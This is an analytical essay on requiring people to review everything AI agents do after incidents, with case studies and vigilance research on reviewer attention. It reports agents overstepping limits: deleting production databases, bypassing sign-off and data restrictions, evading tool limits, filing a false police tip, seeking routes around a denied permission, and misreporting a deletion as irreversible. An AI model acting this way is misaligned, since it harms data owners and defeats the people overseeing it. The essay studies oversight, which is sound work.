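# Reviewing everything an AI agent does after an incident: how long human review holds up, and what can replace it

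## What it means for people to review everything an agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using other software. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, but agents now also file expense claims, answer customers and draft reports. Sometimes they do damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented failures of AI systems in use. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. After an incident like this, organisations often decide that a person must check everything their agents produce. Whether that works depends largely on how many faults the reviewers notice, how much they can read, and how many weeks they can keep it up.

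An agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An agent filing travel expenses, for example, reads a photo of each receipt, extracts the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy. Whoever sets up the agent largely decides how often it stops. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An organisation can therefore tighten review overnight by changing how the agent is deployed, without changing the underlying model.

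### Two checkpoints in one coding task

People can check an agent's individual actions before they run, or its finished work before anyone uses it. They usually check actions through permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action. They usually check finished code through pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to review before adding them to the shared code.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug that charges some customers tax twice. In Manual mode, the agent first searches and reads files, which needs no approval under the rules in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. It then asks for approval to change the tax function, and the developer approves the edit. It asks again before running the tests. The developer can approve the test command once or choose "don't ask again", which permanently lets the same command run without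 a prompt in that project.

One test fails because a database lacks a column, so the agent proposes a migration, a command that changes the structure of a database. This is the prompt that matters, because the command is harmless if the project's settings point to a test database but could be disastrous if they point to the production database, which holds live customer data. The command may look the same in both cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempted migrations against a production database.

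When the tests pass, the agent saves its changes on a branch, a separate line of the code, and opens a pull request. The pull request's page shows every changed line, the results of automated tests and the discussion so far. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, says in *About pull requests* that they help catch bugs before they reach the main code and keep a record of what changed and why. GitHub also has its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked Copilot for the work cannot supply an approval that the project requires, so a colleague has to.

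The two checkpoints catch different things. The colleague sees the whole change at once and may notice that the new tax function breaks refunds, which the developer could easily miss while approving edits one at a time. But the colleague's review comes too late to stop a migration that ran an hour earlier.

Outside software, the equivalent of a pull request is a draft that someone reads before it goes out. Here too, the reader can miss errors, or nobody may read the draft at all. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report that contained fabricated research and quotations, and according to Wang and colleagues, the errors were discovered only after publication.

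### What counts as exhaustive review

Exhaustive review is a rule that a person must check every agent action or every piece of agent output in a stated scope. That scope might be "every command that touches production" or "every pull request an agent opens", and the work required may differ a hundredfold between the two. Even the setting that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for "reviewing every action yourself" leaves out reads, so an agent can open a file full of passwords without asking for approval.

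A rule also has to specify that the reviewer is a person. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval towards the approvals a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, but when it is on, a company whose policy reads "every pull request needs an approval" could comply without a person reviewing the code. The software also has to enforce the rule. In another case that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

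Some agents show a plan and ask for a single approval of all of it. Even if a person reviews every plan, some actions may go unreviewed, because the agent may depart from the plan once it starts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated the plan as a reliable stand-in for what the agent would do.

Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with exhaustive review:

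- Under sampling, a person checks some of the items and the rest go through unseen.
- Under monitoring with the power to interrupt, the agent runs without asking while a person watches and can stop it.
- Under review after the fact, a person reads the record once the actions have taken effect.

Monitoring is already common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator agent that requires a person to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Claude Code users move towards monitoring on their own as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns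 compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest in supervising. That seems plausible, though an interruption rate alone can't show that people interrupt at the right moments.

Interrupting an agent takes time, however, and some failures happen too quickly. A coding agent running in the editor Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Review after the fact requires a way to undo the damage. When Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's cache, it erased an entire drive partition, and recovery largely failed. Wang and colleagues list both cases. A permission prompt is attractive because it requires neither quick reactions nor the ability to undo damage, but the person still has to recognise the bad command.

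### Counting what gets through

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions or defects put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. An escape is a harmful action or defect that passes review. If people review N items, a share p of them is harmful, and the catch rate is c, then on average

escapes = N × p × (1 − c)

If an organisation's agents perform 1,000 actions a day and 1% are harmful, its reviewers see all 1,000, including the 10 harmful ones. On average, they stop 6 and miss 4 if their catch rate is 60%, but stop only 1.5 and miss 8.5 if it is 15%.

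The lower figure is close to the result of an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command. The 60% is an assumed rate for a far more attentive reviewer, and the 1% is also an assumption. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on its public programming interface are irreversible, but that category includes every email to a customer, most of which do no harm, so the harmful share could well be much smaller. Escapes would fall in proportion. If 0.1% of actions were harmful, the same organisation would have 0.4 or 0.85 escapes a day, depending on the reviewer, which is still several a week.

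These are averages. If each action is harmful independently of the others, the probability that no harmful action gets past review in a day is about e^(−4), or 2%, at the higher catch rate and about 1 in 5,000 at the lower one.

A review rule sets how many actions people see, but not their catch rate, c. Once people review all 1,000 actions, whether 4 or 8.5 harmful ones escape depends on the reviewers' attention, knowledge and time. If the agents' output doubles and nothing else changes, escapes double too. To get back to 4 a day, reviewers would have to raise their catch rate from 60% to 80% while reading twice as much.

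Two checkpoints in a row help when both could catch the same fault. If a developer stops 15% of bad edits at the prompt, and a colleague then stops 60% of the remainder in the pull request, 34% of the bad edits get through. This assumes the colleague checks code just as carefully when someone has already approved it. The calculation also doesn't apply to commands that do damage as soon as they run, because the developer can stop those only at the prompt.

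The formula doesn't account for severity, so a ruined scratch file counts as much as a lost database. It uses one catch rate for all faults, although a reviewer might stop nearly every crude deletion and almost no subtle logic errors. It also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects every request has a catch rate of 100% even though the agents get nothing done.

### The argument against relying on it

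The case against exhaustive review as a permanent arrangement has four premises:

1. Reviewers' catch rate falls as time passes and as errors become rarer.
2. Even fresh reviewers miss much.
3. Agents' output outgrows the capacity to review it.
4. The strict rules that organisations make after incidents erode.

Exhaustive review cannot be an organisation's main long-term safeguard when it uses agents. The organisation can still review everything for a short period, for example for a fortnight while engineers work out why a database vanished.

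In the formula, fatigue and rarity lower the catch rate, c, which was not high to begin with. Growing output raises N and probably lowers c as well, since the same reviewers have less time for each item. Erosion removes some items from review, so their catch rate is zero. If errors become harder to catch as they become rarer, making agents better reduces escapes by less than it reduces errors. Suppose the harmful share falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, and the catch rate drops from 60% to 15% as a result. Escapes then fall from 4 a day to 0.85, which is less than a fivefold improvement.

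*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where errors could do significant harm, but warns that it is often impractical and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that long use of such systems weakens the skills a reviewer needs. The evidence that review itself erodes over time is less direct. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, but this reflects users' own preferences, not rules that a company imposed after an accident.

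Human review can still be useful when reviewers miss most harmful actions. In the example above, reviewers who stop only 15% of harmful actions still stop about 375 in a working year of 250 days, and one of those might have wiped the customer database. Anthropic now has a second AI model check commands by default on several of its plans, which gives it a commercial reason to play down manual approval. Yet it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

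An organisation also learns from review how its agents fail. To test that automatic check, Anthropic needed real examples of agents overstepping their instructions. It collected 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of them, a rate the company could hardly have measured without human review.

Human review also makes someone answerable for what the agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the principle that an agent should pause before a consequential action and resume only on an explicit, recorded human decision. The record identifies someone who had the authority to refuse. That has some value to a customer, a court or a regulator even if the reviewer misses many faults, but it can also leave a tired employee with the blame for a fault that few people would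 have spotted.

Mitchell and colleagues pose the most direct challenge. They agree that overseeing agents degrades the overseer, and conclude that developers and employers should support the overseer better. They suggest enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. If measures like these could keep the catch rate up as output grows, at a bearable cost, the first three premises would be much weaker.

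## When a response to an incident is an overcorrection

A company that orders its staff to check everything after an incident may be acting sensibly, even if the rule can't last. It may also be overcorrecting. An overcorrection is a response to an incident that reaches beyond what the failure and the remaining uncertainty justify, or outlasts that justification. Three signs help to identify one:

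- Scope: the rule reaches beyond the mechanism that failed.
- Cost: the rule costs more than the harm it plausibly prevents.
- Ending: the rule has no condition for ending.

A response that shows one of these signs isn't necessarily an overcorrection. Backups, for example, have no condition for ending and don't need one, because they take little effort and the reason for them never goes away. A condition for ending matters most for rules that take up people's time on every item, because the total time grows with output and the rules can remain official policy long after people stop following them.

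Applying the scope test requires finding out what failed. Suppose an agent was able to wipe a database because its login allowed it. Requiring people to read all agent-written code would cover thousands of changes unrelated to logins, and it would leave the next agent with the same access.

The cost test needs some arithmetic. If reviewing one item costs r and one escape does harm H, then reviewing an item is worth the cost, on average, when

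p × c × H > r

where p is the harmful share and c is the catch rate, as before. The product p × c is the share of all items that reviewers stop because they are harmful. Assume that a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, and that an escape costs $100,000. Review then pays if reviewers stop at least one harmful item in every 2,000. If an escape costs only $1,000, they have to stop one in every 20. A rule that covers both kinds of item could be a bargain for the payment system and a waste for an internal dashboard. The inequality leaves out the cost of delay, which can be larger than the reviewer's wages.

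### Amazon, from December 2025 to October 2026

Amazon responded to two sets of failures within a few months, and the company and the press disagree about much of what happened.

The earlier failure was the thirteen-hour interruption in December 2025 involving Amazon's Kiro agent. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, the agent deleted and recreated the environment that a cost calculator ran in. Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, a role misconfigured with the wrong access rights, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 cloud regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access".

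Whether that was proportionate depends on what the phrase means. If it means that a second engineer must approve who or what gets access to production, the rule closely matches the cause of the incident, because the access was what went wrong. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* describes the fix as peer review of AI-generated production changes. That rule would be much broader, and a shrinking staff would have to carry it out, since Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. On either reading, Amazon's statement gives no condition for ending the rule.

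In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website failed several times within a week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost another 6.3 million. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, says Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the 2 March outage. The 5 March outage followed a production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process.

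Amazon's retail engineers met on 10 March to discuss the outages. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting. Ars Technica quoted the note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single faulty change could do a lot of damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the newspaper also reported that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed the claim that attracted most attention, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change.

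Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off. It says only one of the outages involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says none of the outages involved AI-written code.

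Internal documents also described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing those systems had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, said these "temporary safety practices" would add "controlled friction" while the company invested in "more durable solutions".

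Amazon's denial and the reports of a reset can both be true. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a reset that applied to changes in certain systems, whoever or whatever wrote them, while Amazon denied that there was a rule aimed at people who use AI. The two accounts of the cause could also both be right, because they cover different periods. Amazon's statement covers outages from about one week, while Treadwell's note, according to NDTV, described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025.

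If Amazon's account is accurate, the reported sign-off rule would have failed the scope test badly. It would have required senior engineers to review AI-assisted code, when the problem was that a colleague had trusted an outdated wiki page. Amazon says it dealt with that problem by updating its internal guidance, a much smaller response.

The reset does better, partly because making engineers use the approval tool addresses the 5 March outage directly, as long as the software enforces it. The case for the second reviewer is weaker, because a change that skips the approval process skips both reviewers. If Amazon lost just one dollar of profit on each missing order, the 5 March outage cost $6.3 million. That would pay for 63,000 hours of review at $100 an hour, or about 188 hours for each of the 335 systems. If the reset prevented one more outage of that size, it was probably worth it. The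 reset also had an end date, but requiring a result would have been a stronger condition, because a rule with an end date lapses whether or not anyone has learned anything.

Amazon's 90-day reset began in mid-March and was due to end in mid-June. Amazon doesn't appear to have said publicly how it ended, whether outages fell or whether the second reviewer stopped anything. A fall in outages would have been hard to interpret anyway, because companies impose such rules after unusually bad weeks, which more ordinary weeks tend to follow, and because the reset changed several things at once.

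In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, criticised the practice of having people approve agents' actions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his interview with The Register, a technology news site. Brandwine said that people repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

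Brandwine would rather hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, and limit what the agent can do. Amazon gives each agent its own identity in the logs, bans certain destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions and narrows them for each task. He described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it, which is close to what the press says Kiro did. Denying permission wasn't enough, because the agent looked for another way to do the same thing. Telling the agent that the action would disrupt production worked much better, he said, though he gave no figures.

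Brandwine's remarks are an experienced engineer's opinion, not evidence of how the reset went. He works in security, while the reset took place in the retail business. He was also talking about one person approving a rapid stream of actions, which is a different job from reading a colleague's change to a payment system. Hembree (2026) also points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells services for running agents and would sell more of them if customers dropped human checkpoints.

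Amazon then revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) published it on 27 October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, and Bishop (2026) covered it a week later in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. The accompanying memo says that Amazon should judge engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, though it adds that they currently correlate well with results. The guideline concerns the engineer's role, so reading it as a verdict on the events in March would be a stretch. But the point about measures applies to any review rule, because a company can easily show that two people approved every change without knowing whether the approvals prevented an outage.

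### Changing the system instead

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database containing records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*. The agent told the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, that the deletion was irreversible, but the next day he found that Replit's rollback feature restored everything.

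Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on 20 July that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases "to prevent this categorically". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post. Replit first offered the separation as a beta for new apps and planned to extend it to everyone. It could instead have required a person to approve every database command.

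An app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which holds the database's address. Replit now sets this to a development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The development database can hold test accounts and sample records. If an agent runs the same deletion command during development, it destroys only development data. Nobody has to recognise the command as dangerous, so the catch rate doesn't matter for this failure.

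The separation passes the scope test almost perfectly, and it adds no work each time an agent runs another command. It has no end condition and doesn't need one. Some risks remain, because if an agent writes a faulty feature and the owner publishes it, the feature still runs on live data.

Anthropic's response in October 2026 was blunter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. The company says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

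In one alarming case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on inventing tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. It landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent a false tip through a police form. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The Philadelphia police flagged the tip as spam and took no action on it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

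Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, well beyond the runs that went wrong. A ban on submitting forms would have been a narrower fix for the false tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of the behaviour occurred in ordinary internal use, which the shutdown doesn't cover. While access is off, Anthropic can't test its models on the live web, which may make some evaluations less realistic.

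But a model had done something it shouldn't have, and Anthropic hadn't noticed for weeks. Fixing the instructions would deal with only the first failure. Anthropic also said the cut-off would end once it confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". That condition would be stronger with a number, such as the share of staged violations that the monitoring must detect.

### The outages of November 2026

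In mid-November 2026, a run of outages in the United States grounded flights, stopped emails and disrupted banks. Many people suspected AI, and Fortune ran a headline on 17 November about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". Officials said the outages were not the result of a coordinated cyberattack.

AI did play an indirect part in some of them. Forlini (2026) explains in *'A failure of implementation'* that AI models were finding security flaws faster than technical staff could safely fix them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented patches to the banking outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

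A rule that people must review all AI-written code would miss what went wrong that week, though it would be easy to defend in public. In these accounts, AI found the flaws, and the trouble began when people rushed out the fixes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, said that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A second approver looking at the same recommendation would know no more than the first. Better test systems, or a map of which services depend on the software being patched, would give both approvers information they could use to judge the patch.

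More review would also give attackers more time to exploit a flaw, because the flaw stays open while its patch waits for approval. Steinhauer thinks the disruption is justified for now, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Whether he is right depends on how quickly attackers exploit the flaws. That will vary a lot from one flaw to the next, and a single review rule for all of them doesn't account for the difference.

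### Why organisations reach for review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, when he found that people who had been told the outcome of a historical episode rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't. An investigator reading an agent's log after a deletion already knows which command matters, so the command looks alarming and it seems that any reviewer would have stopped it. But a reviewer at the time would have seen it among hundreds of harmless ones. Hindsight therefore makes managers overestimate how many harmful commands reviewers would catch, which makes review look more useful than it is.

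Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision worse when it turned out badly. An engineer who lets an agent work unsupervised 500 times takes much the same risk each time, but if the agent deletes something on the last occasion, only that occasion leads to a new policy. The bias also leads organisations to neglect near misses. To Amazon's credit, it says it added safeguards after the Kiro interruption even though the impact was small.

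Blame also leads managers to add human review. Those who blame the agent want a person to check it, and those who blame the engineer, as Amazon did over the Kiro interruption, want a second engineer to check the first. In either case, they can add a reviewer without asking why one mistake could do so much damage. Amazon did raise that question in March, when it said that its systems had allowed an error to have a broader impact than it should have. Adding a reviewer also gives managers someone to blame next time. The Next Web reports that IBM has called human-in-the-loop review "liability laundering".

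Ordering review also lets managers show that they are acting. They can order it the same afternoon, without building anything, and customers understand it immediately. The burden falls on reviewers a little at a time over many months, so the total never appears in one place. Managers can resist the pressure to order review, as Masad did when he announced a change to Replit's system within two days of the deletion. But Replit knew what had failed and how to fix it. A manager who announces only a durable fix that will take months appears to be doing nothing.

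### Checking everything while the failure rate is unknown

Reviewing everything straight after an incident makes sense because nobody yet knows how often the agents fail. One deletion in a month of use is compatible with a wide range of failure rates, and another could happen soon. The investigators may not have found the cause, and until they do, they can't say whether a rule covers more than that cause. In the meantime, reviewing everything stops some harm and shows how the agents go wrong. A critic who calls this an overcorrection is probably relying on hindsight, because the failure rate looks obviously low only after several months without another incident.

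The argument justifies a period of review, and an organisation can estimate how long it should last. In the earlier example, review was worth its cost if reviewers stopped at least one harmful item in 2,000. At exactly that rate, they would stop three in 6,000 on average, and the probability that they would stop none is about e^(−3), or 5%. An organisation that has reviewed 6,000 items and stopped nothing harmful therefore has fairly good evidence that review isn't worth its cost. Reviewing that many items takes six days at 1,000 agent actions a day, but 120 working days at 50 pull requests a day, which is longer than Amazon's reset.

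This calculation uses only what reviewers stop, so it doesn't require the catch rate, but it also can't show that the agents are safe. If reviewers stop nothing, there may have been nothing to stop, or they may have missed problems because they weren't looking. Planting known, harmless errors in the work can help show which is true. The review should end or change in either case, but if the reviewers weren't looking, the organisation needs another safeguard before it relaxes the review.

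People also don't have to do all the checking. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into outside systems. At ten minutes a run, people would have needed about 23,500 hours to read them all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts in which a fourth incident was later found. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

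A search like this can reduce uncertainty about past failures much faster than human review can, but it can't stop the next failure. It also depends on searching the right records for the right thing, and Anthropic's first search failed because it didn't use the right records. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the agent it checks, particularly when both are versions of the same model.

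The argument from uncertainty supports Amazon's reset. Treadwell's note described a trend whose causes Amazon was still working out, and the rules covered a limited set of important systems and had an end date. The argument also supports Anthropic's cut-off, because Anthropic had just learned that its monitoring missed things and couldn't know how many.

It does much less for peer review of all AI-generated production changes, if that is what Amazon introduced after the Kiro interruption. By its own account, Amazon knew that a misconfigured role was to blame, so it could look for other misconfigured roles without having anyone read code. The reported senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes is harder to judge. If AI-assisted changes really had been causing outages since the third quarter of 2025, a few weeks of sign-off would have been a reasonable way to find out how. If the only link to AI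 was one engineer who took bad advice from an old wiki, the senior engineers had very little to find out.

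## Why attention fades: the vigilance decrement and the rarity of errors

An organisation that reviews everything after an incident needs reviewers who stay attentive while almost everything they see is harmless. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since 1943, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on.

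Mackworth built a simple imitation of a radar screen, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements, and the observer had to report each skip.

Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low. Shalev calls the fall drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews, reports a fall of about 10% after half an hour and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

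The half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging the observer to try harder, did the same for a while. Mackworth also told some observers to expect more signals whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. That is discouraging for managers who hope to keep reviewers alert by reminding them what is at stake. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports, however, that telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or even eliminate the decrement.

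Later experiments mostly agree on the timing. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection of stationary signals declined only slightly, with nearly all of the decline in about the first 35 minutes. He thought poorly of the studies, few of which had measured how well people detected the signal when fresh.

These findings cover hours, but a review rule lasts for weeks. Teichner noted that practice reduced misses in at least two studies, but he suspected that people also try less hard with each session. He based this suspicion on his own experience of sitting through many such experiments.

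### Two ways to miss a bad command

Signal detection theory separately measures how well someone can tell signals from non-signals and how ready they are to report a signal. In the earlier example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer stops 6 of the harmful ones. Suppose the reviewer also rejects 50 harmless actions.

| | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer approves it |
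|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit: 6 | Miss: 4 |
| Harmless action | False alarm: 50 | Correct rejection: 940 |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing here, because it means that the reviewer rightly saw nothing wrong and approved the action.

The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts rejecting. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

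d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer in the table has a hit rate of 60%, which is the same thing as the catch rate, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. That gives a d′ of about 1.9.

If the catch rate falls to 33% while false alarms stay at 5%, sensitivity drops to about 1.2, so the reviewer has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. But if false alarms also fall, to 1%, sensitivity is still 1.9, and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to reject actions.

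A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs rest, training or better information, such as a prompt that shows which database a command will change. A reviewer who is reluctant to reject actions needs a reason to reject more often, and the organisation has to accept the extra false alarms. In this example, moving the criterion back would stop about 2.7 more harmful actions a day but add 40 false alarms, about 15 for each extra harmful action stopped. Those false alarms are worth accepting if the harmful action would delete a customer database, but not if it would only ruin a scratch file.

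A company that records only its catch rate can't tell which problem it has. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same criticism of vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate*, since common tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate either quantity reliably.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decrement to the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured the criterion. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, however, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the large majority of them. Klein and Feltmate give the average effect size in that meta-analysis as 0.71. See and colleagues calculated it by dividing the fall in sensitivity by the random variation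 left in each experiment, which excludes stable differences between people. The effect would probably be smaller on the more usual scale, which includes those differences.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses were not real. If observers make almost no false alarms, greater caution can reduce only their hits, which appears in the formula as a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in some animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they counted every response, but not when they compared only responses to the four-legged animals with responses to the other animals.

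Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss can be an illusion, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence. They also discuss the possibility that detection falls because people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. If the reviewer in the table approved 40% of actions without reading them, the catch rate would drop to 36% and false alarms to 3%. The formula would give a lower sensitivity and a more cautious criterion, though neither would have changed for the actions the reviewer did read. Better information in the prompt wouldn't help with the actions the reviewer didn't read.

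The shift in criterion may be partly a sensible adjustment. Observers often start by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. Reviewers are likely to adjust in the same way after an incident. They start by expecting many harmful actions and reject 56 a day, then learn over several quiet weeks that about 10 a day deserve rejection. Reducing rejections towards 10 feels like better judgement, but some of the actions they stop rejecting will be harmful.

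### Tired, bored or thinking of something else

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argue that watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which participants' reported fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which more demanding tasks produced larger decrements, and others in which lack of sleep did.

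But if observers had run out of resources, a telephone message shouldn't have revived them. Defenders of the depletion theory could reply that the brain keeps an energy reserve and draws on it when a task seems worth the effort. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss such a proposal, based on glycogen stored in brain cells, but say it needs more testing. Results from complex displays are also hard to explain with the theory. In several experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decrement, although they missed signals throughout.

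Another explanation is that the work is monotonous and demands too little, so people get bored and start thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do, and in which their minds wandered more as time passed. Making a task more varied or engaging has also improved performance. But boredom alone doesn't easily explain why harder tasks often produce larger decrements. One study found that both light and heavy mental loads caused a marked decrement while an intermediate load did not, but researchers haven't always been able to replicate this result.

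Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that mental resources stay constant, but the mind tends to wander by default, and people gradually lose the control that keeps their attention on the task. The evidence is still limited. One study found that people whose control declined more also showed a larger decrement, but the correlation was fairly small, and another study found no decline in control. The account also doesn't clearly explain why control should weaken. One suggestion is that people constantly weigh, without noticing, the value of continuing against that of doing something else. That would explain why rewards help, and perhaps why they help only briefly.

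The 1995 meta-analysis doesn't settle which theory is correct. If people were simply using up their mental resources, they should lose more sensitivity when events come faster. The loss did grow steeply with event rate in two of the four types of task that See and colleagues compared, but it shrank slightly in the other two. Klein and Feltmate don't expect a single explanation to cover everything, which seems right. Still, the theories suggest different fixes. Shorter sessions would help an exhausted reviewer, but a bored one might do better with longer and more varied work, such as investigating a suspicious change instead of approving 40 harmless edits.

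### Missing what is rarely there

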